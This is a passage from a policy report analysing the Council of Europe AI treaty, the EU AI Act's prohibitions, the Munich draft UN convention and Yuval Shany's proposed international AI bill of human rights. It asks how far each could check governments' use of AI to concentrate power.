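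The drafters reply that other treaties already cover security work. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply to intelligence agencies, so their surveillance must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The drafters also describe the national security exemption as narrow. It applies only while an activity really concerns national security, and it does not cover other uses of the same AI system. The AI treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

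The exemption does not permit abuse, because unlawful surveillance remains unlawful, but it does make abuse harder to detect. The AI treaty mostly adds procedures to older law: documenting systems, assessing risks, informing the people affected and giving an independent body the power to check. An intelligence service that claims the exemption escapes those procedures, and without them outsiders will struggle to learn whether it is respecting human rights. The treaty also does not specify who decides whether an activity concerns national security. In practice the government will decide first, and perhaps a national court later.

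Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, and they note that other international law still covers military AI. The exclusion has no condition about democratic institutions, so the only binding treaty on AI does not cover the route to a coup that worries Forethought most, an army of machines that obeys one person.

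### Signed by many, ratified by one

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification, with no date of entry into force.

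Some websites have misreported the treaty's ratification status. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but none of them had, and France has not signed the treaty.

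The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required but not as one from a member state, so the treaty needs four more, including three from members of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, since the Union treats the subject as its own responsibility. The three member ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed. The treaty would enter into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. If that came on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The United States helped negotiate the text and signed on the first day, but GPPi thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

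Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who works as an analyst in Washington, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report on his essay, explains that it is hard law because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or a code of ethics, but that in practice it mainly expresses support because its institutions have not started work. Governments gain a reputation for backing human rights in AI as soon as they sign, and the broad wording does not force them to change their domestic rules straight away. Signing still has some legal weight, since signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

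Parliamentary votes, legal reviews and talks between ministries can all delay ratification. Portfolio adds that some governments may also delay for political reasons, because entry into force would start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations of good AI regulation. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial strategy and security may not want that pressure, especially if their competitors have not accepted it.

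Two years without entering into force is not long for such a treaty. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985, and it now has parties well beyond Europe. But the recent pattern fits Jimoh's reading better. Five more states have signed since September 2025 and no state has ratified, so governments seem more willing to sign than to ratify. Ratification by four small European countries would bring the AI treaty into force without including any state that is home to a leading AI company.

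### How the EU would carry it out

European lawmakers finished the AI Act and the treaty almost simultaneously in the summer of 2024, as Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) point out in *Regulating AI from Europe*. The Union could therefore ratify the treaty without writing new rules, and the European Commission (2025) proposed implementing it through the AI Act and other existing Union law. For companies selling in the EU, the treaty would thus add little to the duties on documentation, risk management and transparency that they already face or soon will.

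The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover much of what Article 16 of the treaty requires, until at least December 2027. If the treaty entered into force before then, the EU would have to rely on its other laws, such as data protection law, to meet those requirements.

The Act's outright prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Article 5 of the Act contains them, and several bear on political power.

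| Prohibited practice | What it would stop a government from doing | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition, or other remote biometric identification, by police in public places | Scanning a demonstration for known opponents | Searches for victims, imminent threats such as terrorism, and suspects of serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation. Matching recorded footage later is not banned |
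| Using biometric data to infer political opinions, race, religion or union membership | Programming cameras to pick out a minority or likely dissidents | Inferring opinions from posts, purchases or contacts |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Collecting every citizen's face from social media | Using passport or police photographs |
| Social scoring | Denying someone housing because of unrelated behaviour | Scoring that is relevant and proportionate |
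| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality | Treating someone as a future offender because of her personality | Supporting a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Manipulative techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Some covert manipulation of citizens | Systems meant to influence voters, which the Act classes as high-risk |

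Some of these bans would have applied to the cases in China and Russia had they happened in the EU. Cameras that pick out Uyghurs by their faces would be illegal, as would a live search of metro passengers for people who had merely attended a protest. But the distinction between live and later matching leaves a large gap. In 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a rule aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Police who photographed the marchers and later compared the photos with a database could argue that they had not used a live system, though the effect on someone deciding whether to march would be much the same.

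The penalties also suit companies better than governments. A firm that breaks the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Like the treaty, the Act has a security exemption, which covers AI systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. This is narrower than the treaty's exemption for activities "related to" national security, but unlike the treaty's, it has no condition about respecting democratic institutions.

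None of the Act's bans forbids an AI system just for favouring a party or a leader. A biased system might still break the ban on social scoring, the high-risk rules or equality law, depending on what it did. A ministry would not breach Article 5 merely by asking a company to build such loyalty into its software.

### A ruling party orders a loyal AI system

Suppose the treaty is in force, and a European country outside the EU has ratified it. The prime minister's office buys an AI assistant from a private company for every ministry. The assistant sorts benefit claims, chooses businesses for tax inspection and drafts answers to complaints. The government says the aim is to save money. A secret annex to the contract requires the company to train the system to favour supporters of the ruling party, send tax inspectors to opposition donors, and report civil servants who override its advice.

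The treaty applies in full, whatever the country chose about private companies, because the government is a public authority and the company acts on its behalf. The order breaks Article 4, since the country's human rights obligations forbid discrimination based on political opinion, and it also breaks the principle of equality in Article 10. The order is close to the clearest possible case under Article 5, because the state itself is using AI to undermine democratic institutions. A proper risk assessment under Article 16 should have stopped the project before the first ministry installed the model. Until that point, the research exemption might have protected the company's work on it.

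The government's strongest legal argument would be that the assistant is a defence against foreign interference. It could then drop the risk assessment, documentation and independent oversight for whatever part of the system really protected national security. According to the treaty's drafters, benefit claims and ordinary tax inspections would still be covered, even if the same software handled them. The exemption should also not apply to punishing opposition donors, because it requires respect for democratic institutions. But a government willing to write the secret annex would probably claim the exemption anyway, and the overseers would not see the documents that disprove its claim.

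The result changes with the buyer:

| Who orders the loyal system | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| A benefits or tax office | Yes, in full |
| The police, for ordinary crime | Yes, unless national security is at stake |
| The intelligence service | The government can claim the exemption, subject to its condition |
| The army | No |
| The party itself, with its own money | As private activity, so it depends on the country's declaration |

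A shop owner who gave money to the opposition and then had three tax inspections in a year could complain to a national authority under the rules that Article 14 requires, but she would first have to suspect that software had chosen her. A campaign group could find the pattern much sooner by comparing the inspections of hundreds of donors, though it could bring the complaint only if national law allowed it. The independent body under Article 26 would be best placed to examine the system itself. But the explanatory report lets states place oversight functions inside government departments, provided that they work independently, and a ruling party that controls appointments can weaken such a body without abolishing it.

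Another country that had joined the treaty could raise the matter in negotiations or at the Conference of the Parties. Neither that country nor the shop owner could take the government to court under the treaty. Her strongest international remedy would be under the older European Convention on Human Rights. After trying the national courts, she could go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court accepted that people can sometimes challenge a secret surveillance system without proving that it had targeted them. The Court can also find that a government restricted rights for a hidden purpose, such as silencing an opponent.

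People in Japan or the United States could not take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, even if their countries ratified the AI treaty. Neither country lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so they would depend entirely on national courts and agencies. Some academics have responded to these limits by drafting a stronger United Nations convention.

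In every country, a complaint about the loyalty itself would probably depend on an official or engineer revealing the annex, and the treaty has no provision to protect anyone who does so.

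## The Munich draft for a United Nations convention

The Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights is a draft written by academics and is not legally binding. It grew out of a one-day summit at the Technical University of Munich on 16 July 2024, run by the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) and Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva. More than 50 experts from five continents attended, according to Globethics' *AI and Human Rights Summit concludes successfully in Munich* (2024). They discussed which uses of AI to ban and how the duties of multinational companies should differ from those of public bodies. IEAI's *International AI and Human Rights Summit* (2024) describes the document that came out of the workshops as a second draft, so the organisers already had a text before the summit.

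Alexander Kriebitz, Caitlin Corrigan and Auxane Boch are the named authors of the version that followed. The institute posted it online and asked for comments by 31 December 2024. In its announcement, *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (IEAI, 2024), the institute accepted that the text does not establish a binding framework and said it wanted to start a debate. It also hoped to take the draft in 2025 to the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states.

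The Munich draft names social media providers among the companies that governments should hold accountable, even though Facebook paid for the institute's first years with a $7.5 million grant announced in 2019.

### What the convention would require

In *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, a white paper with two dozen contributors, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) explain what a convention should contain and say that the Munich draft covers all of it. Nearly all the duties fall on states. A state would have to avoid violating rights with AI and prevent others from doing so, which might take new laws or even a change to its constitution. It would also have to support uses that help people enjoy their rights, in fields such as education, healthcare and clean energy.

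The draft would require states to ban any use of AI that is by its nature incompatible with the UN Charter or human rights law. The white paper's examples include systems that incite ethnic hatred, make sexual images of people without their consent, or enable cybercrime and misinformation. Including misinformation is risky in a treaty meant to restrain governments, because a ruler who wanted to close a newspaper could call its reporting misinformation and cite the treaty. Kriebitz and Corrigan acknowledge in a note that such terms need careful definition to protect freedom of expression.

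The white paper proposes special precautions in healthcare, workplace safety, employment, education, the courts, policing, public administration and critical infrastructure. It also proposes particular care with irreversible decisions.

Individuals would gain rights to opt out of AI systems, to understand algorithmic decisions that affect them, and to contest unjust results. Under the white paper, states need only "consider" a right to be told that an algorithm made the decision. That right seems to need the firmer commitment, because people cannot contest an algorithm's decision, or opt out of it, if they don't know an algorithm is involved.

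The draft's demand on companies would change existing law the most. Home governments generally have no duty to regulate what their companies do abroad, but Kriebitz and Corrigan would oblige states to hold multinationals accountable for the harm their AI does anywhere in the world, including harm in the supply chain, such as the mistreatment of data labellers in Kenya and child labour in Congolese mines that supply minerals for electronics. Article XII deals with AI used across borders and with indigenous peoples and minorities, a subject that Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) develop further in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*.

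To monitor this, the white paper proposes a UN special rapporteur on AI, data and human rights. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council. They can write to governments, publish reports, and visit countries that invite them.

### The argument for one global treaty

Kriebitz and Corrigan mainly criticize today's rules for being fragmented. Many countries have no law on AI, and laws elsewhere mostly deal with harm inside one territory, so a multinational can protect its users in one region and neglect them in another. Sarah Hechler of the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for businesses, made the same point at the Munich summit, saying that even the EU's AI Act covers only certain companies in one region (IEAI, 2024). National rules can also change with the government. The white paper came out a month after President Trump revoked his predecessor's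 executive order on AI, and its editors cite the revocation as a reason not to rely on single governments.

They also argue that Europe and North America have dominated the writing of AI rules. As a result, they say, existing treaties and laws neglect indigenous peoples, the workers who label data and moderate content, and countries that use AI systems designed elsewhere. For example, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), five Latin American countries helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty, but by July 2025 no country of the "Global Majority" had signed it. These are roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that have had little say in such rules.

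The Munich group does only somewhat better by its own standard. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab (2025) lists 24 contributors to the white paper, 19 of whom have affiliations only in Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand. The other five have ties to institutions in South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria, Lebanon and India. None is affiliated with an institution in Latin America or China, and both coordinators work in Munich. Affiliations do not show where people come from, and a volunteer group can't be expected to cover every region at the start, but a UN negotiation would have to be far more representative.

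A more representative negotiation could also produce a weaker treaty. The Council of Europe's much smaller group had to accept exemptions for national security and let states choose how to cover private companies. A UN conference would add China, Russia and many governments that buy surveillance systems, and those governments would not necessarily represent the people being watched. Kriebitz and Corrigan want indigenous communities, youth organisations and civil society to take part, but only states would vote on the text.

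Negotiators would also disagree about money. Kriebitz and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that required more of rich countries than of poor ones, as an example of how law can allow for unequal resources. A similar AI treaty would appeal to countries with no AI industry. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, partly because the protocol set no targets for developing countries, and a treaty on AI companies would need US participation at least as much.

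### From Geneva to Stellenbosch

The organisers took their proposal to Geneva in March 2025, where they held a day of discussion with some 20 participants and then a panel during the Human Rights Council's 58th session. IEAI's *Building Momentum for a Global AI and Human Rights Framework* later described this as a formal presentation to the Council, but the institute's first account calls it an official side event, a meeting that outside organisations hold while the Council is in session. The Council did not debate the draft or vote on it. More than 90 people came, according to Globethics' *Towards ethical AI governance* (2025), and the panel called for a special rapporteur, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and an international institution to govern AI.

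Muhammadou Kah, The Gambia's ambassador in Geneva, has given the clearest support of any serving diplomat. He spoke at the Munich summit, and IEAI reports that he called for a convention at the Geneva panel and referred to the Munich draft. The Gambia is small, but it has experience of starting cases that larger states avoid, having taken Myanmar to the International Court of Justice in 2019 over the persecution of the Rohingya. It also sits on the Human Rights Council until the end of 2027 and could introduce a resolution there itself.

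Germany's support is harder to judge. Nicole Manger, who coordinates AI governance at the German Foreign Office, spoke on the same panel and argued that non-binding agreements were not enough. But she had commented on the white paper before publication and later co-wrote the paper on cultural rights under a different affiliation. Her involvement does not amount to a German government position. The organisers' reports of these meetings mention no government that has proposed the draft as its own.

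In August 2025 the group met again at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Kah and Manger attended, along with an adviser to the African Union, the chief information officer of the Cherokee Nation and the health minister of the Western Cape. *International policy dialogue* (Brand, 2025), an account by one of the organisers, reports broad agreement that the world needs a binding framework. Participants also raised problems that European drafters tend to overlook, such as AI models that work poorly in African languages or make assumptions that do not suit poorer countries. They wanted any global treaty to fit with an emerging African convention on AI.

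An African convention on AI might come sooner than a UN one, but it could still take years. The African Union adopted a treaty on cyber security and data protection in 2014, and the treaty did not get the 15 ratifications it needed until 2023. An AI convention could set conditions for companies that want to sell to African governments, but it could not make the United States or China regulate those companies at home.

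By 2026 the organisers were asking the more basic question of whether global frameworks were still feasible. Participants discussed this at a roundtable in Munich on 21 May, along with how to build consensus among governments that increasingly distrust one another, according to IEAI's *Successful Roundtable on AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape* (2026). Official UN talks on AI have meanwhile gone ahead, but they have not centred on the Munich text. In a session description published in ITU's *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights and Multistakeholder* (2026), the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil observed that human rights "have featured less" in the new global forums.

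### Would it reach concentration of power?

Kriebitz and Corrigan warn that governments may use AI "with the explicit aim of consolidating power" and suppressing dissent. At the summit, the ethicist Marcello Ienca also spoke of imbalances in the concentration of power where AI is developed. But the white paper's proposed duties mostly concern harm to people and groups, and hardly address the power of those who cause it.

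| Danger | Closest provision in the white paper | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler uses AI to track opponents | Ban on uses that conflict with human rights law; precautions in policing | Anyone able to make the ruler stop |
| An executive gives a model a secret loyalty | Transparency, human oversight and accountability | A duty to let outsiders inspect unreleased models |
| An automated army obeys one person | Links to the law of armed conflict and to talks on autonomous weapons | A rule on who may command the machines |
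| A few companies own most of the compute | Accountability for harm by multinationals | Any limit on ownership, or help in changing supplier |
| Institutions no longer need people | Right to opt out of AI systems | A duty to keep enough staff to make opting out possible |

The ban is the strongest of these proposals. It would cover the Moscow police's use of metro cameras to find protesters. Kriebitz and Corrigan's white paper criticises earlier agreements for neglecting military AI, and it does not propose a security exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's treaty. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights did not stop the Moscow police, so a second prohibition would do more to clarify the law than to prevent such abuses.

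The right to opt out could have a larger effect than the Munich draft claims. A welfare claimant who can insist on a human caseworker has an alternative when the software refuses her, which comes close to meeting Marciniak's test. If many people used the right, the office would have to keep caseworkers, who can question an order or leak a document. But a government could comply cheaply by keeping one clerk with a six-month queue, so the right would need a rule on waiting times or staffing to be effective.

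One of the white paper's priorities for the Human Rights Council is to promote the use of AI to find evidence of abuses by member states. Investigators could, for instance, analyse satellite images of detention camps in countries that refuse to admit them. This would give a government's critics some of the technology's power without requiring the government's consent.

The white paper does not ask states to limit compute, split up companies or keep several suppliers. Kriebitz and Corrigan expect AI to bring economic and political shifts that nobody can yet describe, and they want a "living document" with general clauses that its parties can update. The parties could add rules on concentration later, but by then the companies and governments that such rules would restrain might have more influence over the update than they have now.

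### Who would negotiate and enforce it

Kriebitz and Corrigan suggest starting with a UN General Assembly resolution that sets out principles, and they want the Human Rights Council to lead the work towards a treaty. They point to the Council's record, which includes the Guiding Principles on business and its 2021 recognition of a right to a healthy environment. Neither is legally binding. In 2014 the Council voted to start negotiating a binding treaty on companies and human rights, by 20 to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and Germany were among those voting against, and the negotiators still had no agreed text at the end of 2025.

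The United States, the most important government, is also missing from the Council. President Trump ended American participation on 4 February 2025, sixteen days before the white paper appeared. Any UN member could join treaty talks, and the United States might still do so under another president, but it has a poor record with the treaties that the white paper uses as models. It signed the conventions on discrimination against women, the rights of the child and the rights of people with disabilities, but has ratified none of them.

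Villalobos and Maas (2024) argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves room for detail later, may be the most workable kind of AI treaty if it combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. The Munich proposal has the wide scope. Within it, governments are most likely to agree on matters such as sexual images made without consent, which few would defend. They disagree much more about surveillance, the control of armies and the companies they regard as national assets. A treaty built on existing agreement would therefore tend to leave out the rules that matter most for the concentration of power.

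Enforcement would require powers that no international body now has. Inspectors would need the right to examine an AI company's models, training records and code, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors examine nuclear material in states that have agreed to it. Someone would also need the power to rule on complaints from people in one country against a company in another, and to enforce those rulings. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, home to most leading AI developers, can each veto them. Kriebitz and Corrigan concede that international law has no universally accepted enforcer.

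The special rapporteur could do none of this, but the post could be created before the rest of the plan is in place. The Human Rights Council could create it by majority vote, without a treaty or American consent. The rapporteur could then publicly ask a government how its welfare software works or why it used cameras to monitor a demonstration, though the government could decline to answer.

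## Shany's proposal for an international AI bill of human rights

Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, also wants worldwide human rights standards for AI. He worked with the Committee for eight years, he says in a podcast interview for the University of Oxford's *Accelerating AI Ethics* (2025). In November 2025 he published a white paper at Oxford setting out seven rights for an "international AI bill of human rights". Shany would first put these rights in a non-binding declaration and leave a treaty until later, while Kriebitz and Corrigan want a convention that binds states. In a comment for the University of Oxford (2025), he warned that safeguards might later be too expensive or impossible to add, but said he did not want to stop AI from advancing.

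### Why he chose human rights

Shany compared human rights law with more than a dozen laws, treaties and declarations that governments have written about AI. Human rights belong to everyone, and nobody can lose them, although a state may restrict many of them under the three-part test. They also rank above ordinary law and mainly bind states. Shany adds that the main human rights treaties are moderately detailed. They list between ten and thirty rights and typically describe what each covers, what the state must do and when it may restrict the right.

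None of the texts he examined has all these features. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data law, protects people only where there is some connection with the EU. If a local lender's software turns down a borrower in Nairobi, she has no claim under it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine, but lets them waive it by consenting. Shany doubts that this consent means much, since most people agree to online terms without any real choice. He thinks the EU's AI Act resembles consumer protection law more than human rights law, because it mostly regulates how companies build and sell their systems.

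The Council of Europe's treaty, by contrast, is too vague. It requires states to ensure "adequate" transparency, which gives officials little idea of what to do. Its drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the negotiations told Shany that they dropped the idea as politically unrealistic. His bill would supply much of that list.

Shany also expects human rights to carry moral weight with companies and the public. People could use them to press technology firms for specific changes. By contrast, he finds the firms' ethical principles often too vague and subjective. He says human rights constrain power but offers little evidence of how often they have done so, and researchers disagree about how often they have.

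### Where existing rights run out

Shany thinks the rights to privacy and non-discrimination already cover much of what AI threatens, and mainly need more detailed rules. Other rights protect people only in certain settings. He finds almost nothing in existing law that gives people a right to deal with another human being.

| Proposed right | What existing law covers | What Shany would add |
|---|---|---|
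| Access to AI systems | Courts could read it into the rights to health, education and the benefits of science | Safety and quality standards, and a choice of systems where several exist |
| Privacy-related protection from harmful uses of AI | The right to privacy covers most of it | Rules for a system's whole life, and bans on the most intrusive surveillance |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | The ban on discrimination covers most of it | Testing for bias, and protection for groups that the law does not yet list |
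| Transparency and explainability | Some official decisions, such as court judgments, need reasons | Notice that an algorithm is in use, and explanations a layperson can follow |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion forbids outright control of the mind | Protection against weaker forms of deceit and exploitation |
| A human decision and human interaction | Fair-trial rules, and the ban on degrading treatment in extreme cases | A new right |
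| Accountability for harm caused by AI | The right to an effective remedy | Responsibilities for everyone who builds, sells, uses or oversees a system |

The right against bias shows why Shany wants more detail. A lender's model might charge people more for loans because users of their web browser tend to repay late. Discrimination law does not protect users of a particular browser as a group, but most of them might be poor or belong to one minority. Shany would extend the law to such indirect categories and require developers to test for unequal results.

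Manipulation is harder to define. Governments nudge people to stop smoking, advertisers steer them between brands of soap, and players of virtual reality games choose to be deceived. Shany would judge each technique by the means used and the harm done. He also warns that filtering out all misinformation could amount to censorship, which makes his proposal safer than the Munich white paper's suggested ban on AI systems that enable misinformation.

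The right of access comes closest to addressing economic concentration. Shany wants AI systems to work with one another, and users to be able to choose between them when several are reasonably available. A hospital with that choice could leave its supplier more easily, as Marciniak's test requires. But the right does not require anyone to create a second supplier where there is only one.

Shany's proposal also differs from the Council of Europe's treaty in how it treats security. He criticises the broad security exemptions in the GDPR and the AI Act, proposes none of his own, and would apply the three-part test to intelligence services. It is unclear whether governments would agree to this, even in a declaration.

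### The right to a human decision

Shany gives two reasons for this right. The first is that AI systems may be biased, opaque or unreliable, and people should be able to avoid them when their rights are at stake. The second is dignity. A machine cannot feel compassion for a claimant and treats her as a set of data points, and Shany thinks people may find it humiliating to be under its authority. The first reason will lose force if the systems improve, and a patient might then insist on using AI, as the right of access that Shany also proposes would sometimes allow. Better systems would not weaken the argument from dignity, but that argument depends on a view about what people owe one another that not everyone shares.

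The right would cover decisions with serious consequences, such as those on immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not the choice of posts in a social media feed. It would also apply to recommendations that officials routinely follow. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2023, when it ruled that a German credit agency's automated score could itself count as a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The right to human interaction would cover sensitive relationships, such as those between teacher and student, doctor and patient, or judge and defendant.

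AI could still assist with all of these. A public office could comply by having a person supervise the system, or by offering an appeal to someone with real power to change the result. Shany accepts that automation makes sense for calculating tax or issuing parking tickets, where people expect it and can appeal. But he thinks the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, national legislation and consent are too generous. In criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, he would not let people consent to a decision made only by a machine, because society has its own interest in keeping humans involved. In other cases, he would normally let people choose a machine's decision if they clearly prefer it.

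### The right to accountability

Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already guarantees a remedy to anyone whose rights are violated, even by someone acting in an official capacity. Its drafters wanted to stop officials from using their position to escape responsibility. With AI, the people responsible may not be officials, and there may be dozens of them. One company designs a model, another adapts it, a third installs it and a ministry uses it. Each can blame the others, and perhaps none of them foresaw or intended the harm.

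Shany would therefore give everyone in the chain some responsibility, including any international organisations involved. They would have to assess risks, test systems before release, keep reviewing them and handle complaints. These duties need not depend on anyone making a claim. When someone does make one, he suggests strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, or requiring the company to prove it did not cause the harm. States would also have to cooperate when the victim and the company are in different countries.

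Shany's limits on liability weaken this considerably. He accepts "safe harbours", rules that shield companies from liability if they follow the industry's best practice, provided that general compensation funds or something similar look after the victims. He would also scale compensation to how predictable the harm was and how carefully the company tried to prevent it. That is fair to a careful developer, but it would also reduce what a company owed for harm from a system it had chosen to release when nobody could predict the system's behaviour. Strict liability would solve this, but Shany recommends it only for unspecified "certain cases".

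### Soft law before a treaty

Shany tested his ideas in four consultations organised with human rights centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. None of the centres is in Asia or Latin America, which is awkward for a proposal that relies on universality. Participants spoke on a non-attribution basis, so readers have only his account of what they agreed on.

By that account, participants broadly supported human rights standards on AI but disagreed over whether these required a new bill. Some preferred to let courts, academics and sector-by-sector rules develop existing law. Participants agreed much more widely that governments were unlikely to conclude a global treaty and that any such treaty would be heavily diluted. Shany thinks this pessimism may reflect international tensions and the hostility of the current US administration to most AI regulation. Participants were only slightly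 more hopeful about adding an AI protocol to a regional human rights treaty.

The Council of Europe's negotiations give some reason for pessimism. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* quotes a complaint by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, that the negotiators ignored calls to avoid blanket exemptions and allowed vague wording to turn rights into general principles.

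A soft-law text avoids most of that bargaining because governments risk less by accepting it. An international organisation, professional association or university could adopt one fairly quickly. Judges could then use it to interpret existing treaties, and governments could turn it into binding law when it became politically feasible. Shany also argues on principle that elected and representative bodies should settle the content before it binds anyone.

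The drawback of soft law is that it postpones the hardest question, that of binding obligations for companies. Shany writes that choosing soft law lets him largely "skirt" this question, though he thinks the law should eventually impose such obligations. Rivers reports in *London Consultations on the need for, and feasibility of, an International AI* that experts at a related discussion in London in July 2025 asked whether human rights law could control powerful companies.

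A soft-law text can also disappear quickly. Shany admires the format of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which followed each of its five rights with an explanation, practical expectations and real examples. But he describes the Blueprint as abandoned. It belonged to one administration, and the next did not keep it. A declaration by the UN General Assembly would be harder to drop, since no single government could withdraw it. A university's declaration would last, but governments could ignore it from the start. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Bill of Human rights*, the project's page at Oxford, names no government or international body that has adopted the list.

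### The two precedents

Shany relies on two cases in which soft law came before binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights led to the two Covenants, and John Ruggie's principles on business and human rights led to legislation on corporate due diligence.

| | Universal Declaration | Ruggie's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-law text | 1948 | 2011 |
| Regional law | European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950 and in force from 1953 | EU due diligence directive, adopted in 2024 and applying from 2029 |
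| Global treaty | Covenants adopted in 1966 and in force from 1976 | Talks since 2014, with no agreed text |

Work on what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights began during the Second World War, when agreement between governments looked hopeless. The novelist H. G. Wells and the lawyer Lord Sankey produced a declaration of rights in 1940, and the American Law Institute completed another draft in 1946. Shany concludes that private groups can prepare a text while governments are unlikely to agree, so that it is ready when agreement becomes possible.

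The comparison is too favorable to the AI bill in one respect, because the Declaration came with a promise of a treaty. By the end of 1947, the UN's Human Rights Commission had decided to write a binding covenant as well as a declaration. Even so, the Covenants did not enter into force until 28 years after the Declaration was adopted, and the United States has still not ratified the economic one. If the UN adopted an AI declaration in 2027 and the same interval applied, the treaty would enter into force in 2055. Forethought's researchers think AI capable of helping with a coup could plausibly exist by 2035.

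The Declaration also succeeded because the war had changed governments' minds. Support for an AI bill might likewise come only after a scandal. That delay could be acceptable for harms such as biased lending or deceptive chatbots, but not for a coup, because the new ruler would then decide whether the country joined.

Ruggie's principles have influenced national and regional law more than treaties. Germany passed a supply chain law in 2021, and *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, lists nine countries that began work on similar laws in 2025 and 2026, including Brazil, India and South Korea. Shany's best example is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their business and deal with them. He mentions it repeatedly, as proof that soft law can become binding and as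 a model for checking AI companies.

Three months after his white paper, the EU cut the directive back. The amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The directive now covers European companies only if they have 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It will first apply in July 2029, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The EU also removed the common rules on civil liability, so each member state will decide whether victims can sue, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026).

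The directive would probably still cover the leading American AI developers. It applies to non-EU companies with a turnover of €1.5 billion in the Union, which OpenAI or Anthropic would reach by earning about 3 per cent of its current revenue there. But the directive deals mainly with a company's own operations and its suppliers, so it would do little about a police force that bought a model and misused it.

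The treaty talks have gone worse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* lists five drafts between 2018 and 2023. The twelfth round of negotiations, in October 2026, produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February. The United States has left the talks, and the EU attends and makes statements without formally negotiating. Governments still disagree about whether the treaty should cover all companies or only multinationals. According to taz, China and the Gulf states want it to cover only multinationals to protect their state-owned firms.

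They also disagree about where victims may sue, which would matter a lot for AI. If people could sue only where the harm occurred, a Ghanaian injured by an American company's model could win at home but still have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment.

In both precedents, regional law came long before any global treaty, so a European or African protocol may be a better next step than Shany's participants thought. The European Convention on Human Rights was written within two years of the Declaration and provided for a court. Like the planned African convention, a regional protocol would affect American and Chinese companies mainly through the governments that buy from them.

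### Objections to new rights

Many human rights lawyers dislike adding new rights because they fear "rights inflation", in which each new right devalues the others. Shany replies that human rights law has always grown when existing rights left serious needs unprotected. He cites the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and the General Assembly's 2022 recognition of a right to a healthy environment. Most of his seven rights also build on existing ones. The objection is strongest against the right to human interaction, which could extend to many ordinary services unless later drafters define "sensitive" narrowly.

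A second worry is that asking for new rights implies that existing ones don't cover AI. A government accused of discriminating through an algorithm could cite the campaign for a new bill as evidence that existing law doesn't apply. Shany says that his list would add to existing law, which continues to apply in full. A clause saying so would help in court, but companies could still use the argument in public. The Council of Europe's drafters avoided the problem by declaring that they were creating no new rights, but this left the gaps in existing law unfilled.

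Judges could fill those gaps without new negotiations by reading existing treaties more broadly. In the journal article *How far can you go*, Shany (2025) examines how far judges and experts can stretch these treaties to include digital rights. In the white paper, he warns that too much stretching provokes a political backlash and produces "mega-rights", such as a right to privacy so broad that its limits are unclear. He also thinks it is more legitimate for representative bodies to make new law.

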